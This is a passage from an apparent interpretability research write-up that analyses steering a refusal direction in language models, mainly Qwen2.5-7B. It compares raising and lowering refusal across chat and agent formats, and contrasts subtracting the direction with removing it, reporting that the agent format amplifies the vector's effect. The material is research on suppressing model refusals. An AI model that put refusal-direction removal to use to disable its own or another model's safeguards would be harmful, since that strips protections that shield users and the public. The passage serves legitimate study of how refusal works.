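The two arms can be compared in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, because OLMo's experiment on raising refusal failed the validity check and the other models have at most one accepted arm. Since both arms use a refusal direction, the comparison might show whether amplification and suppression work in the same way. In Llama's experiment on lowering refusal, the refusal rate fell from its normal level to zero between two neighbouring doses in both settings, so Pinto couldn't locate a midpoint.

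In Qwen2.5-7B, the chat midpoint was about twice as large for raising refusal as for lowering it. This isn't good evidence of two regimes, because the two arms started from very different refusal rates. Pinto had to test raising refusal on requests the model normally accepts, and lowering it on requests the model normally refuses. In the July data, the unsteered chat model refused none of the first group and 72% of the second.

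Halving a refusal rate of 72% takes a change of about 1.5 in log-odds. The arm that tested raising refusal started with no refusals in 159 requests, so its true starting rate is probably below 2%, and reaching 50% takes a change of about 4 or more. A vector with equal strength in both directions would need a dose at least 2.6 times as large to raise refusal to 50% as to halve the 72% rate. The observed ratio was 1.9, so if anything the vector raised refusal more easily than the starting rate would suggest. However, the two groups contain different requests, and some may be easier to influence than others.

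Comparing the agent with chat within each arm is more informative, because each group of requests is then measured against itself. In the July version, Pinto fitted the log-odds of refusal with one slope for chat and one for the agent. The agent's slope was 1.60 times the chat slope for raising refusal (95% interval 1.49 to 1.76) and 1.59 times for lowering it (1.37 to 1.85). The agent format seems to have strengthened the vector's effect by about the same factor in both directions. The corresponding ratio for a sycophancy vector was 1.02, so the format didn't strengthen steering in general.

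The later fits are compatible with this but less exact. The midpoints imply that the agent setting made the vector 1.60 times as potent for raising refusal and 2.75 times as potent for lowering it. The second figure is very uncertain. If the chat midpoint is accurate, the interval for the shift is consistent with any factor above about 1.4, including 1.60.

A single mechanism would produce equal factors if the agent format only rescaled the dose. The equal factors are weak evidence for a single mechanism, because they come from one model and only a few doses, and because log-odds near a rate of zero depend on a correction the analyst chooses. Two separate mechanisms could also respond equally to the format if both depended on an earlier stage of processing.

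Pinto also compared subtracting the refusal direction with removing it completely. The gain was 1.50 for subtraction and 0.93 for removal, which suggested that the agent setting strengthens the effect of subtraction but not of removal. Pinto later added a correction, noting that subtraction lowered refusal in chat by 32 percentage points and removal by 56. Gains tend to move towards 1 as a response nears its limit, so the larger effect of removal could explain at least part of the difference.

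A direct test of the two-regime question would use borderline requests that the unsteered model refuses about half the time, so that steering has equal room to raise or lower the refusal rate. Sweeping positive and negative coefficients on these requests in both chat and agent settings would show whether the two halves of the curve have the same shape and whether the agent format changes both by the same factor.
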